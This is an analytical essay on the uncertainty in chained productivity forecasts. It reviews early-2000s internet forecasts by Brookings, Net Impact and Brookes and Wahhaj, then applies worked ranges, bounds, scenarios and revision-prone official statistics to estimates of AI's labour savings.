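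Forecasters who use input-output tables can turn a modest saving into a large one. Suppose that half of every industry's costs are purchases from other industries, and that buying online makes those purchases 4% cheaper. Each industry's costs fall by 2%. If every industry passes this on, purchases become another 2% cheaper, which cuts costs by a further 1%, then by 0.5%, and so on. In total, costs fall by 4%, twice the direct saving.

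An error in the 4% would change the total proportionally, but an error in the share of purchases would have a larger effect. If purchases made up 60% of costs instead of 50%, the direct saving would be 2.4% and the total 6%, so a 20% error in the share would change the total by half.

The savings are also hard to interpret. When online competition forces a supplier to cut its price and accept a smaller profit, the buyer gains what the supplier loses, and the economy produces no more than before. Rivlin and Litan (2001) noted in *The Economy and the Internet* that some analysts had counted lower profit margins as productivity gains. A productivity forecast based on purchasing costs has to exclude these transfers, but a survey of buyers can't show how large they are.

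A 5% rise would be about 0.5% a year if spread over ten years, and about 0.24% a year over twenty. Brookes and Wahhaj give the 5% as a long-run figure, so no single year's data could show whether they were right.

### Brookings and the leading firms

Alice Rivlin and Robert Litan led a Brookings Institution task force that forecast the internet's effect on productivity sector by sector. Experts studied eight sectors that made up more than 70% of US GDP, according to *The Economic Payoff from the Internet Revolution* (Litan and Rivlin, 2001). They looked at how the most advanced firms used the internet and estimated what would happen over about five years as the rest of each sector caught up. Rivlin and Litan added up the results and guessed that the internet could add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

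The forecast for manufacturing relied on Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, which estimated that the internet had cut its own costs by more than 5%. Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School assumed that other manufacturers would stay well behind Cisco and save 1% to 2% over five years, or 0.2% to 0.4% a year. Those savings were worth $50 billion to $100 billion. The forecast therefore multiplied one company's estimate of its own savings by a judgement that other manufacturers would achieve 20% to 40% as much.

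Cisco was an unusual manufacturer because it had outsourced most of its production and coordinated its suppliers online. It also sold the equipment other firms would need to copy it. Its savings mattered a good deal to the national forecast. The technology news site CIOL reported the task force's total as $125 billion to $251 billion over five years. If McAfee's figures are on the same basis, they are 40% of that total at both the low and high ends.

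Estimates for other sectors used different kinds of evidence. In health care, Patricia Danzon and Michael Furukawa reported that processing an insurance claim cost $10 to $15 on paper, $2 to $4 with the existing electronic system and perhaps 2 to 4 cents over the web. Moving all claims online could save $20 billion a year. At least one of these figures came from a company that sold electronic processing. In the car industry, Charles Fine and Daniel Raff estimated savings of about 11% but warned that firms would probably get them only once.

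The dollar total of $125 billion to $251 billion matches a gain of 0.25 to 0.5 points a year for five years only if it is the annual saving that firms reach by the fifth year. In a $10 trillion economy, that saving would be 1.25% to 2.5% of output. If the total were the sum of five years of steadily growing savings, the annual saving in the last year would be about a third as large, and so would the effect on growth.

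### Net Impact and the managers' estimates

Cisco sponsored the third forecast, the Net Impact study, which Litan carried out with the economist Hal Varian and the Momentum Research Group. In autumn 2001 they surveyed more than 2,000 managers responsible for their organisations' internet projects and scaled up the answers to the whole country. Cisco's *Internet Business Solutions Expected to Account for 40 Percent of U.S. Productivity* (2001), a press release with preliminary results, reported savings of $155 billion so far and forecast another $373 billion, most of it by 2005.

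The headline share of 40% comes from dividing one forecast by another. The US government expected productivity to grow by 2.1% a year over the next decade, 0.9 percentage points faster than between 1974 and 1995. The researchers calculated that the savings would add 0.36 points a year, which is 40% of that acceleration. If the government had forecast 1.6%, the same savings would have accounted for 90% of the acceleration.

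The 0.36-point estimate also depends on the savings being permanent. An extra 0.36 points of growth a year would raise output by about 3.7% after ten years, or $370 billion a year in a $10 trillion economy. But Cisco described the combined $528 billion in savings as "cumulative". If that was a one-time total spread over ten years, firms would have saved about $53 billion a year, about a seventh as much.

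The survey measured what managers believed their projects had saved, and most of them had little evidence to base this on. More (2002), in *ECON*, a mailing-list digest, summarises an article by Varian reporting that most companies had no formal procedure for tracking the effects of their technology spending. A follow-up survey, the Canadian e-Business Initiative's *Net Impact Study Canada* (2002), found that only 30% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms had set up formal measures. The respondents were also judging projects they had been hired to run.

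Reported savings varied widely by country. Among firms with 50 to 500 employees, the average cut in the cost of goods sold was 10.7% in Canada, 6.9% in the United States and 1.3% in Britain, France and Germany, according to the Canadian e-Business Initiative's 2003 report. Differences that large could reflect how managers in each country interpreted the question as much as the internet's actual effect.

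Net Impact based its growth figure on costs alone, which avoided the worse error of counting sales that had only moved from one firm to another. Firms that reported higher revenue had gained 10.3% on average, mostly by attracting new customers, many of whom must have come from other firms. The Canadian report made a related mistake in its example of a firm with $10 million in sales and $1 million in profit. It combined the average revenue gain and cost saving to get a 154% rise in profit, but assumed that the extra sales cost nothing to supply. If the cost of goods had risen in line with sales before the savings were applied, profit would have risen by about 103%.

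A second version of the Net Impact study in January 2002 added results for Britain, France and Germany. The savings figures soon changed as others repeated them. *The Benefits of Broadband, Part 5* (Macklin and Butler, 2002) gave $373 billion by 2005 and more than $500 billion by 2010, although in the press release the $500 billion figure was for 2005. *Europese bedrijven kunnen fors besparen als ze maar inspelen op e-businessoplossingen*, in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, put future American savings at $5,000 billion by 2010, which is ten times as much and almost certainly a slip.

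Once all three forecasts are converted to a total effect on output, they look less alike than their annual rates suggest.

| Forecast | Starting point | Annual effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookes and Wahhaj | Estimated savings on purchases | 0.5% if spread over ten years | About 5% |
| Litan and Rivlin | Leading firms in eight sectors | 0.25–0.5 points for five years | 1.3–2.5% |
| Net Impact, preliminary | Managers' estimates of savings | 0.36 points for ten years | 3.7% |

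The three forecasts give similar annual rates, but two of them share sources. Litan worked on both the Brookings and Net Impact studies, and Cisco supplied savings figures for the Brookings study and funded the Net Impact study.

### What productivity did

Official figures show a clear rise in US productivity growth after 1995. Varian (2004), in *IT--Key to Productivity Growth in the 1990s*, put it at close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.4% from 1974 to 1994 and just over 2.5% from 1995 to 2000. When the economy slowed in 2000, many economists expected productivity growth to fall below 2%, but it held up better than that, reaching annual rates of 9.5% in the third quarter of 2003 and 2.7% in the fourth.

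The faster growth faded from the middle of the decade. In 2012–2017, productivity outside farming grew by 0.8% a year, according to the figures from Bontadini and colleagues quoted earlier. That is slower than in the years that prompted Solow's remark.

Measurements of productivity growth also changed. Rivlin and Litan put growth since 1995 at about 3% a year, but UNCTAD gives 2.5% for 1995–2000, using data available in 2001. The trade paper Investment Executive summarised a New York Times column arguing that the extra gains of 1999 and 2000 had mostly been a counting error. The half-percentage-point difference equals the largest gain that the Brookings task force expected from the internet.

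### Why the totals can't isolate the internet

A national productivity figure combines every cause of growth, so a decline in one could hide the internet's effect. By Oliner and Sichel's formula, if growth in computing capital had dropped from 36% a year back to 17.5%, with the income share still at 1.8%, the contribution of hardware would have fallen from about 0.65 points to 0.32. That alone would have cancelled nearly all of the 0.36 points that Net Impact predicted, so measured growth could have barely changed even if the forecast was exactly right.

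Growth accounts also don't measure the internet separately. They count servers and network equipment as information technology capital, along with machines that have nothing to do with the internet. Savings from better purchasing or smaller inventories go into total factor productivity, with all other growth that economists can't attribute to labour or capital.

Growth accounts can classify the effect of the same idea differently depending on who gets paid for it. *What's New About the New Economy?* (Bosworth and Triplett, 2001) describes a machine tool factory that assembled its products on the third floor and then struggled to get them down. Someone suggested doing the final assembly on the ground floor, and labour productivity rose at once. The accounts would record a purchased input and no gain in total factor productivity (TFP) if the suggestion came from a consultant who charged its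 full value, but a gain in TFP if it came from an employee who got no extra pay.

Bosworth and Triplett also compared four explanations of the acceleration after 1995, by Jorgenson and Stiroh, Oliner and Sichel, the White House Council of Economic Advisers and the economist Robert Gordon. The figures are in percentage points a year, relative to 1973–95. They don't add up exactly because of rounding.

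| | Jorgenson and Stiroh | Oliner and Sichel | Council of Economic Advisers | Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in labour productivity growth | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Temporary effect of the business cycle | – | – | – | 0.7 |
| More capital per worker | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Better-qualified workers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TFP in making information technology | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
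| TFP in other sectors | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The four estimates of the gains from making computers are fairly close. The estimates differ most for TFP in other sectors, where savings from using the internet would appear. Gordon's estimate there is zero because he attributes half of the acceleration to the boom. Workers and machines are busier when demand is strong. The range from 0 to 0.7 is wider than the whole effect in any of the three forecasts.

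Comparisons between industries are also inconclusive. Rivlin and Litan cite a comparison in The Economist that found essentially no correlation between industries' investment in information technology and their TFP growth. Banking and education had invested heavily and had low or negative growth, although their output is hard to measure. The McKinsey Global Institute, whose research More also summarises, traced almost all of the late-1990s gains to six industries. It thought new management methods, often prompted by competition, mattered more than technology.

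Studies of individual firms can isolate narrower effects. Falk and Hagsten (2015), in *E-commerce trends and impacts across Europe*, estimated that growth in online sales accounted for 17% of labour productivity growth in the European businesses they studied, with the largest gains in small firms. These forecasts will probably never get a more direct test, but the study covers only online sales, and a firm may raise its productivity by taking orders from a competitor that the study doesn't track.

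Some benefits are missing from the statistics. The National Academies give the example of shopping at any hour without travelling, which customers value but GDP leaves out. The economist Alan Blinder thought economic historians would have to work out whether the internet had caused the acceleration in productivity.

### Right about where, wrong about when

Rivlin and Litan expected most of the gains to come from existing industries rather than from the new internet companies, many of which had just collapsed. They expected these gains in routine work such as ordering, invoicing and managing supplies. Their forecast fits McKinsey's finding that wholesale and retail trade gained the most in the late 1990s, though McKinsey credits competition more than technology. Joseph Bailey, who wrote the task force's retail study, expected shops and online sellers to merge into a hybrid as traditional retailers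 added websites and online ones acquired warehouses.

Timing was a much bigger problem. Rivlin and Litan wrote that virtually no one, inside or outside government, had anticipated the acceleration after 1995. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes growth in 1995–1999 as exceeding all but the most optimistic expectations. Official forecasters then expected productivity growth to slow to about 2% by 2010. Growth did slow, but it was stronger in the early 2000s than many economists had predicted and weaker in the following decade.

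In *The "New Economy"*, a commentary for a 2001 conference, Rivlin wrote that economists had "abysmal track records" at predicting when technical change would speed up or slow down, or when investment in technology would affect productivity. They had missed both the slowdown after 1973 and the recovery after 1995. Rivlin described the task force's own figure as a guess and called optimism about the technology "a hunch and a hope".

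The forecasts also included little about how long the gains would last. Rivlin noted that many of the savings the task force estimated were one-time gains, which it had assumed would arrive gradually. Once every firm has moved its invoices online, costs stay lower but stop falling. The task force's figures therefore imply that the boost to growth would end after about five years, even if every estimate was correct. Extending the annual boost of 0.5 points to twenty years would turn a 2.5% gain into one of more than 10%.

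Adoption may have slowed sooner than the Net Impact figures implied. The Canadian e-Business Initiative found that the growth of internet projects among smaller Canadian firms had peaked in 2000 or 2001. In a later report, it found that first-time adoption was also declining in the United States and Europe, and concluded that the initial boom was over. The researchers couldn't tell whether firms were running out of useful projects or just cutting back in a weak economy.

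### How few forecasts anyone can score

Of these predictions, only the official projections of total productivity growth can be checked against outcomes, because they forecast a quantity that the government measures. The Brookings and Net Impact forecasts had dates, but they predicted a contribution that nobody can observe. Brookes and Wahhaj's forecast had neither a date nor a measurable result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could check each link in the job forecasts separately. An equivalent check here would have required returning to the same firms in 2006 and comparing their audited costs with what managers had expected.

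Three forecasts are also too few to show how reliable such estimates usually are, and these three may not be typical. They date from around the peak of the internet boom and the crash that followed, when forecasters could easily mistake a passing mood for a trend. They are well known partly because an investment bank, a leading think tank and a large equipment maker published or paid for them, and two of those organisations had business interests in the technology. Sceptics made predictions too, but Gordon's ranking of the internet as only thirteenth among the major innovations of the previous century is even harder to score than a percentage.

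## How to report and check a chained estimate

An analyst should write out the full chain before multiplying, so that the estimate is easier to check than the internet forecasts.

### A procedure

1. Define each link as a share of the one before. For adoption, the definition might be "of the pay for exposed work in US businesses in late 2026, the share that goes to work people do with AI".
2. Match the units, populations and dates. Where two links don't match, add a conversion between them as a separate link with its own range.
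3. List the sources behind each link and mark any that appear more than once.
4. Set a range for each link and say how likely it is to contain the true value.
5. State the assumed correlations between the errors, even if they are all zero.
6. Combine the ranges.
7. Report the result together with the share of the uncertainty that each link contributes.

The third step matters most for exposure ratings because so many chains use the same ones. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that a bias in an AI rater can distort every analysis that uses its scores.

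The fourth step requires judgement, because a study's published margin of error usually covers only sampling. The range should also allow for differences between raters and between the work studied and the work being forecast. One option is to ask experts, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked nine experts how much AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Estimates from language models simulating experts showed less uncertainty than the human estimates, so an analyst who asks a chatbot for ranges may get ones that are too narrow.

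### A worked range

This example uses three spreads from earlier sections. Mean exposure ranges from 14% to 51% across AI raters, adoption in late 2025 ranges from 18% to 78% across surveys, and many of the gains found in experiments fall between 10% and 30%. Each spread is used as the 90% range of a lognormal distribution, with errors assumed to be independent. Using the spreads this way is generous to the data, since the lowest and highest of a few published figures don't form a real 90% range.

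On the logarithmic scale, the half-width of a range is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of its high end to its low end. For exposure, that is ½ × ln(51 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.65.

| Link | Range | Centre | Half-width | Half-width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of work | 14–51% | 26.7% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Adoption in exposed work | 18–78% | 37.5% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 43% |
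| Labour saved where people use AI | 10–30% | 17.3% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 24% |
| Product | 0.57–5.3% | 1.7% | 1.12 | 1.26 | 100% |

The centres multiply to a saving of 1.7% of all labour. The squared half-widths add to 1.26, and the square root of that is 1.12, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.1 in either direction. If the errors in each pair of links had a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 4.1 and the range would run from 0.4% to 7%.

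Adoption contributes the most uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would reduce the factor from 3.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for exposure and 2.7 for the gain.

Much of the adoption range can be removed without collecting any data. The 18% is a share of firms and the 78% is a share of workers whose employer uses AI, so neither fits the definition in the table. The closest published figure is the estimate from Bick and colleagues' survey that about 28% of workers use AI for a typical fully exposed task. Suppose that everyone involved agrees on that unit and settles on a range of 15% to 35%. The overall factor falls to 2.6, and adoption's share of the variance falls from 43% to 20%. The central result also drops from 1.7% to 1.1%, because the old range was centred on the wrong quantity. (The 28% goes with a broad definition of exposure, so a careful analyst would have to redraw the exposure range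 as well.)

### Simulation, bounds and scenarios

The hand calculation works because every link is lognormal and the chain is a simple product. In other cases, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each link from its distribution, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the range.

Simulation can use distributions that stop at 100%, whereas the lognormal used here gives a 1.4% chance that adoption is above 100%. It can also multiply within each group of tasks before adding the groups together, and subtract costs. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) simulated whether language models would pay for themselves in the teams that monitor companies' computer networks for attacks. They compared the time saved with the cost of running the AI, checking its output and redoing what it gets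 wrong, and found that most of the configurations they tested lost money.

They also report which inputs matter most. For the most accurate models under low uncertainty, letting the AI work fully autonomously raised the upfront investment a deployment could support from about 10% of baseline operating costs to 80–90%. Removing the cost of redoing failed work raised it only to 20%. A manager can act on that comparison without trusting the exact percentages.

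Simulation can also account for shared optimism. Murray and colleagues ran a separate simulation for each expert and then pooled the results. If an expert expects AI to help attackers in every way, that expert's high values stay together, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how different experts' answers correlate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will let experts see where they disagree.

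Bounds need fewer assumptions. Multiplying the three low ends gives 0.25%, and multiplying the three high ends gives 12%. If each link lies within its range, the product must lie between these limits, regardless of the shape of the distributions or how the errors are related. With three 90% ranges, the chance that all three links lie within them is at least 70%. If the errors are independent, the product has a 99.5% chance of falling within the limits. Bounds are the better choice when nobody can defend a particular distribution or correlation. They are often too wide to be useful, but when they are narrow enough to settle a question, the answer is hard to dispute.

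Scenarios work well when one development would change several links at once. If AI agents become much more reliable, for example, exposure, adoption and gains will probably all rise, and a scenario's author can set the three values to match. Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme paths to 2030 do this. Scenarios are also easier to explain to people who have to plan for them. But a scenario has no probability unless its author assigns one, and readers may wrongly assume that the middle of three scenarios is the most likely.

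### The case against a single number

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2018) criticises researchers who report exact predictions that their data and assumptions can't support. He calls this "incredible certitude" and distinguishes several forms of it. In one, rival studies give precise but contradictory answers because they start from different assumptions. In another, researchers extend a result to cases where they have no good reason to think it holds. Both are easy to find among chained estimates of AI's effects.

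Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed US laws would affect the federal budget. In 2017 it estimated that a health care bill would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the response of insurers, employers and patients was hard to predict, but gave no range. Manski suggests the CBO publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes.

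He recommends that researchers start with assumptions weak enough to be credible, report what follows from them, and only then add stronger ones. In the worked example, the ranges alone give 0.25% to 12%. Assuming lognormal distributions and independent errors narrows this to 0.57% to 5.3%. Reporting both ranges shows readers how much of the precision comes from the added assumptions.

The usual argument against reporting a range is that policymakers need one number. Manski recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him in 1988 that clients want a point estimate, not a bound. A single number makes a decision simpler, and it lets people who disagree about the risks work from the same figure. Some uses require one. A budget has to add up, and the US government can't divide seats in Congress among states using a range of populations.

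Manski accepts the point about accounting but says an agency can publish a single figure for the accounts alongside a range. He is less persuaded by the argument from simplicity, because acting as if one number were true rules out some sensible choices. A finance ministry that treats 1.7% as certain has no reason to pay for a better adoption survey or to spread its spending across programmes suited to different outcomes.

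Some evidence also suggests that the public can cope with ranges. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites research showing that publishing the likely size of revisions to British growth figures did not reduce users' trust in the statistical office. The Bureau has included such a range in its productivity releases since 2021.

Still, a long list of uncertainties is hard to use in making a decision. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* recommends that scientists work out which uncertainties matter to the decision and look for options that remain good choices despite them. One way to do this is threshold analysis, which *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* describes as finding the value at which an input would change the decision. Suppose a spending plan is affordable only if AI saves at least 1% of labour.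 In the worked example, the chance of that is about 79%. With exposure and the gain at their central values, the plan is unaffordable if adoption is below 22%. Those two numbers are probably more useful to a minister than the single figure of 1.7% or the full range.

### Official productivity statistics

A range shows how uncertain the analyst is, but only outside evidence can show whether the chain is wrong, and national productivity figures are the obvious source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualised growth of 3.6% for that quarter alone, with only 0.3% in manufacturing.

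US output per hour outside farming grew by 2.2% a year between late 2019 and late 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5% a year of 2007–2019 but the same as the average since 1947.

These figures change after publication, often by more than the effect that an analyst hopes to find. The later figure for the end of 2025 comes from Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, the figures for early 2026 from Quartz (2026), and the long-run averages from Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*

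| Annual growth in US output per hour | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Average for 2000–2015 | 2.18% | 1.86% |

Glaser and colleagues found that the first estimate for a quarter changes by an average of 1.64 percentage points over the next five years. Growth over a full year is more reliable, because the quarterly figures are annualised, which magnifies their errors about fourfold. Even long averages change, as in March 2026, when new data on hours worked raised the growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That 0.2-point revision is larger than the 0.12 points a year that Acemoglu expects AI to add to labour productivity.

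The choice of hours data matters more in the United Kingdom. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour was 8.8% above its 2019 level by the new official method, but 3.4% above it using hours from the older labour force survey. The gap is about 0.7 percentage points a year.

A rough calculation shows how large an effect of AI would have to be before it stood out in the US figures. In Glaser and colleagues' data, the revised quarterly growth rates have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If quarters are independent, the difference between two ten-year averages has a standard error of:

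2.9 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.65 points

Growth would therefore have to change by about 1.3 points a year to fall outside the normal 95% range. The threshold may be somewhat lower, because a quarter with overstated output tends to be followed by one with understated growth. An effect as large as Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points or Anthropic's 1.8 would probably show up. Acemoglu's would be too small, as would the top of the worked range, which is about 0.5 points a year if spread over a decade.

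As with the internet, even a clear change would not be enough to identify the cause. The economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed the recent US growth to strong spending and weak hiring, and the article doesn't mention AI. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles note a suggestion in the Financial Times that AI adoption may have contributed to Britain's strong third quarter, but the aggregate figures can't confirm it.

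The statistics are more useful for ruling out extreme results. US output per hour rose by about 7.3% between 2022 and 2025. If AI had saved 12% of labour by then, the upper bound in the example, and workers had turned all of the saved time into output, output per hour without AI would have fallen by more than 5% in three years, which is hard to believe. With a labour saving of 5.3%, growth without AI would have been about 0.5% a year, which is possible but low. With a saving of 1.7%, it would have been about 1.8% a year, close to normal. The low end of the range passes just as easily, so this check can only lower the upper bound.

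### Firms and recorded forecasts

Studies of firms can detect smaller effects because they have a comparison group. Suppose productivity growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Comparing 1,000 firms that adopt AI with 1,000 similar firms that don't gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the smallest detectable effect is about 1.8 points. With 10,000 firms in each group, it falls to about 0.6 points.

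With the central values for exposure and the gain, the chain predicts that a firm using AI for half of its exposed work would save about 2.3% of its labour. A study of 1,000 firms in each group could therefore just about test the chain. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. If better-managed firms adopt first, their advantage will look like an effect of AI, however large the sample is. A staged rollout, like the one in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer-support study, gives a fairer comparison, though usually within a single employer. Neither design shows whether one firm's gain came at a competitor's expense.

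An analyst can test each link separately by recording a forecast for it in advance. Each forecast gives a range, a date and the published series it will be checked against, such as the Census Bureau's adoption rate for October 2027. It also needs a rule for handling changes to the series, since new wording alone raised the Census rate from about 10% to 17%. Once the actual figures are published, anyone can substitute them for the forecasts one link at a time, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did with its job projections, to find which link caused the error.

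This check can detect fairly small errors in an adoption forecast. The Census rate has moved by 1.4 points between consecutive rounds through noise alone, so a forecast that misses by 3 or 4 points is probably wrong. The check is much weaker for the gain, because no agency publishes regular figures on how much time AI saves.

Testing whether ranges are well calibrated takes many forecasts. Well-calibrated 90% ranges for three independent links will all contain the true values only 73% of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Over twenty independent forecasts, a well-calibrated analyst has only a 4% chance of missing five or more, compared with 76% for an analyst whose "90%" ranges contain the truth 70% of the time. Twenty forecasts that all depend on the same adoption rate would be a much weaker test, because one surprise could make most of them miss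 together.
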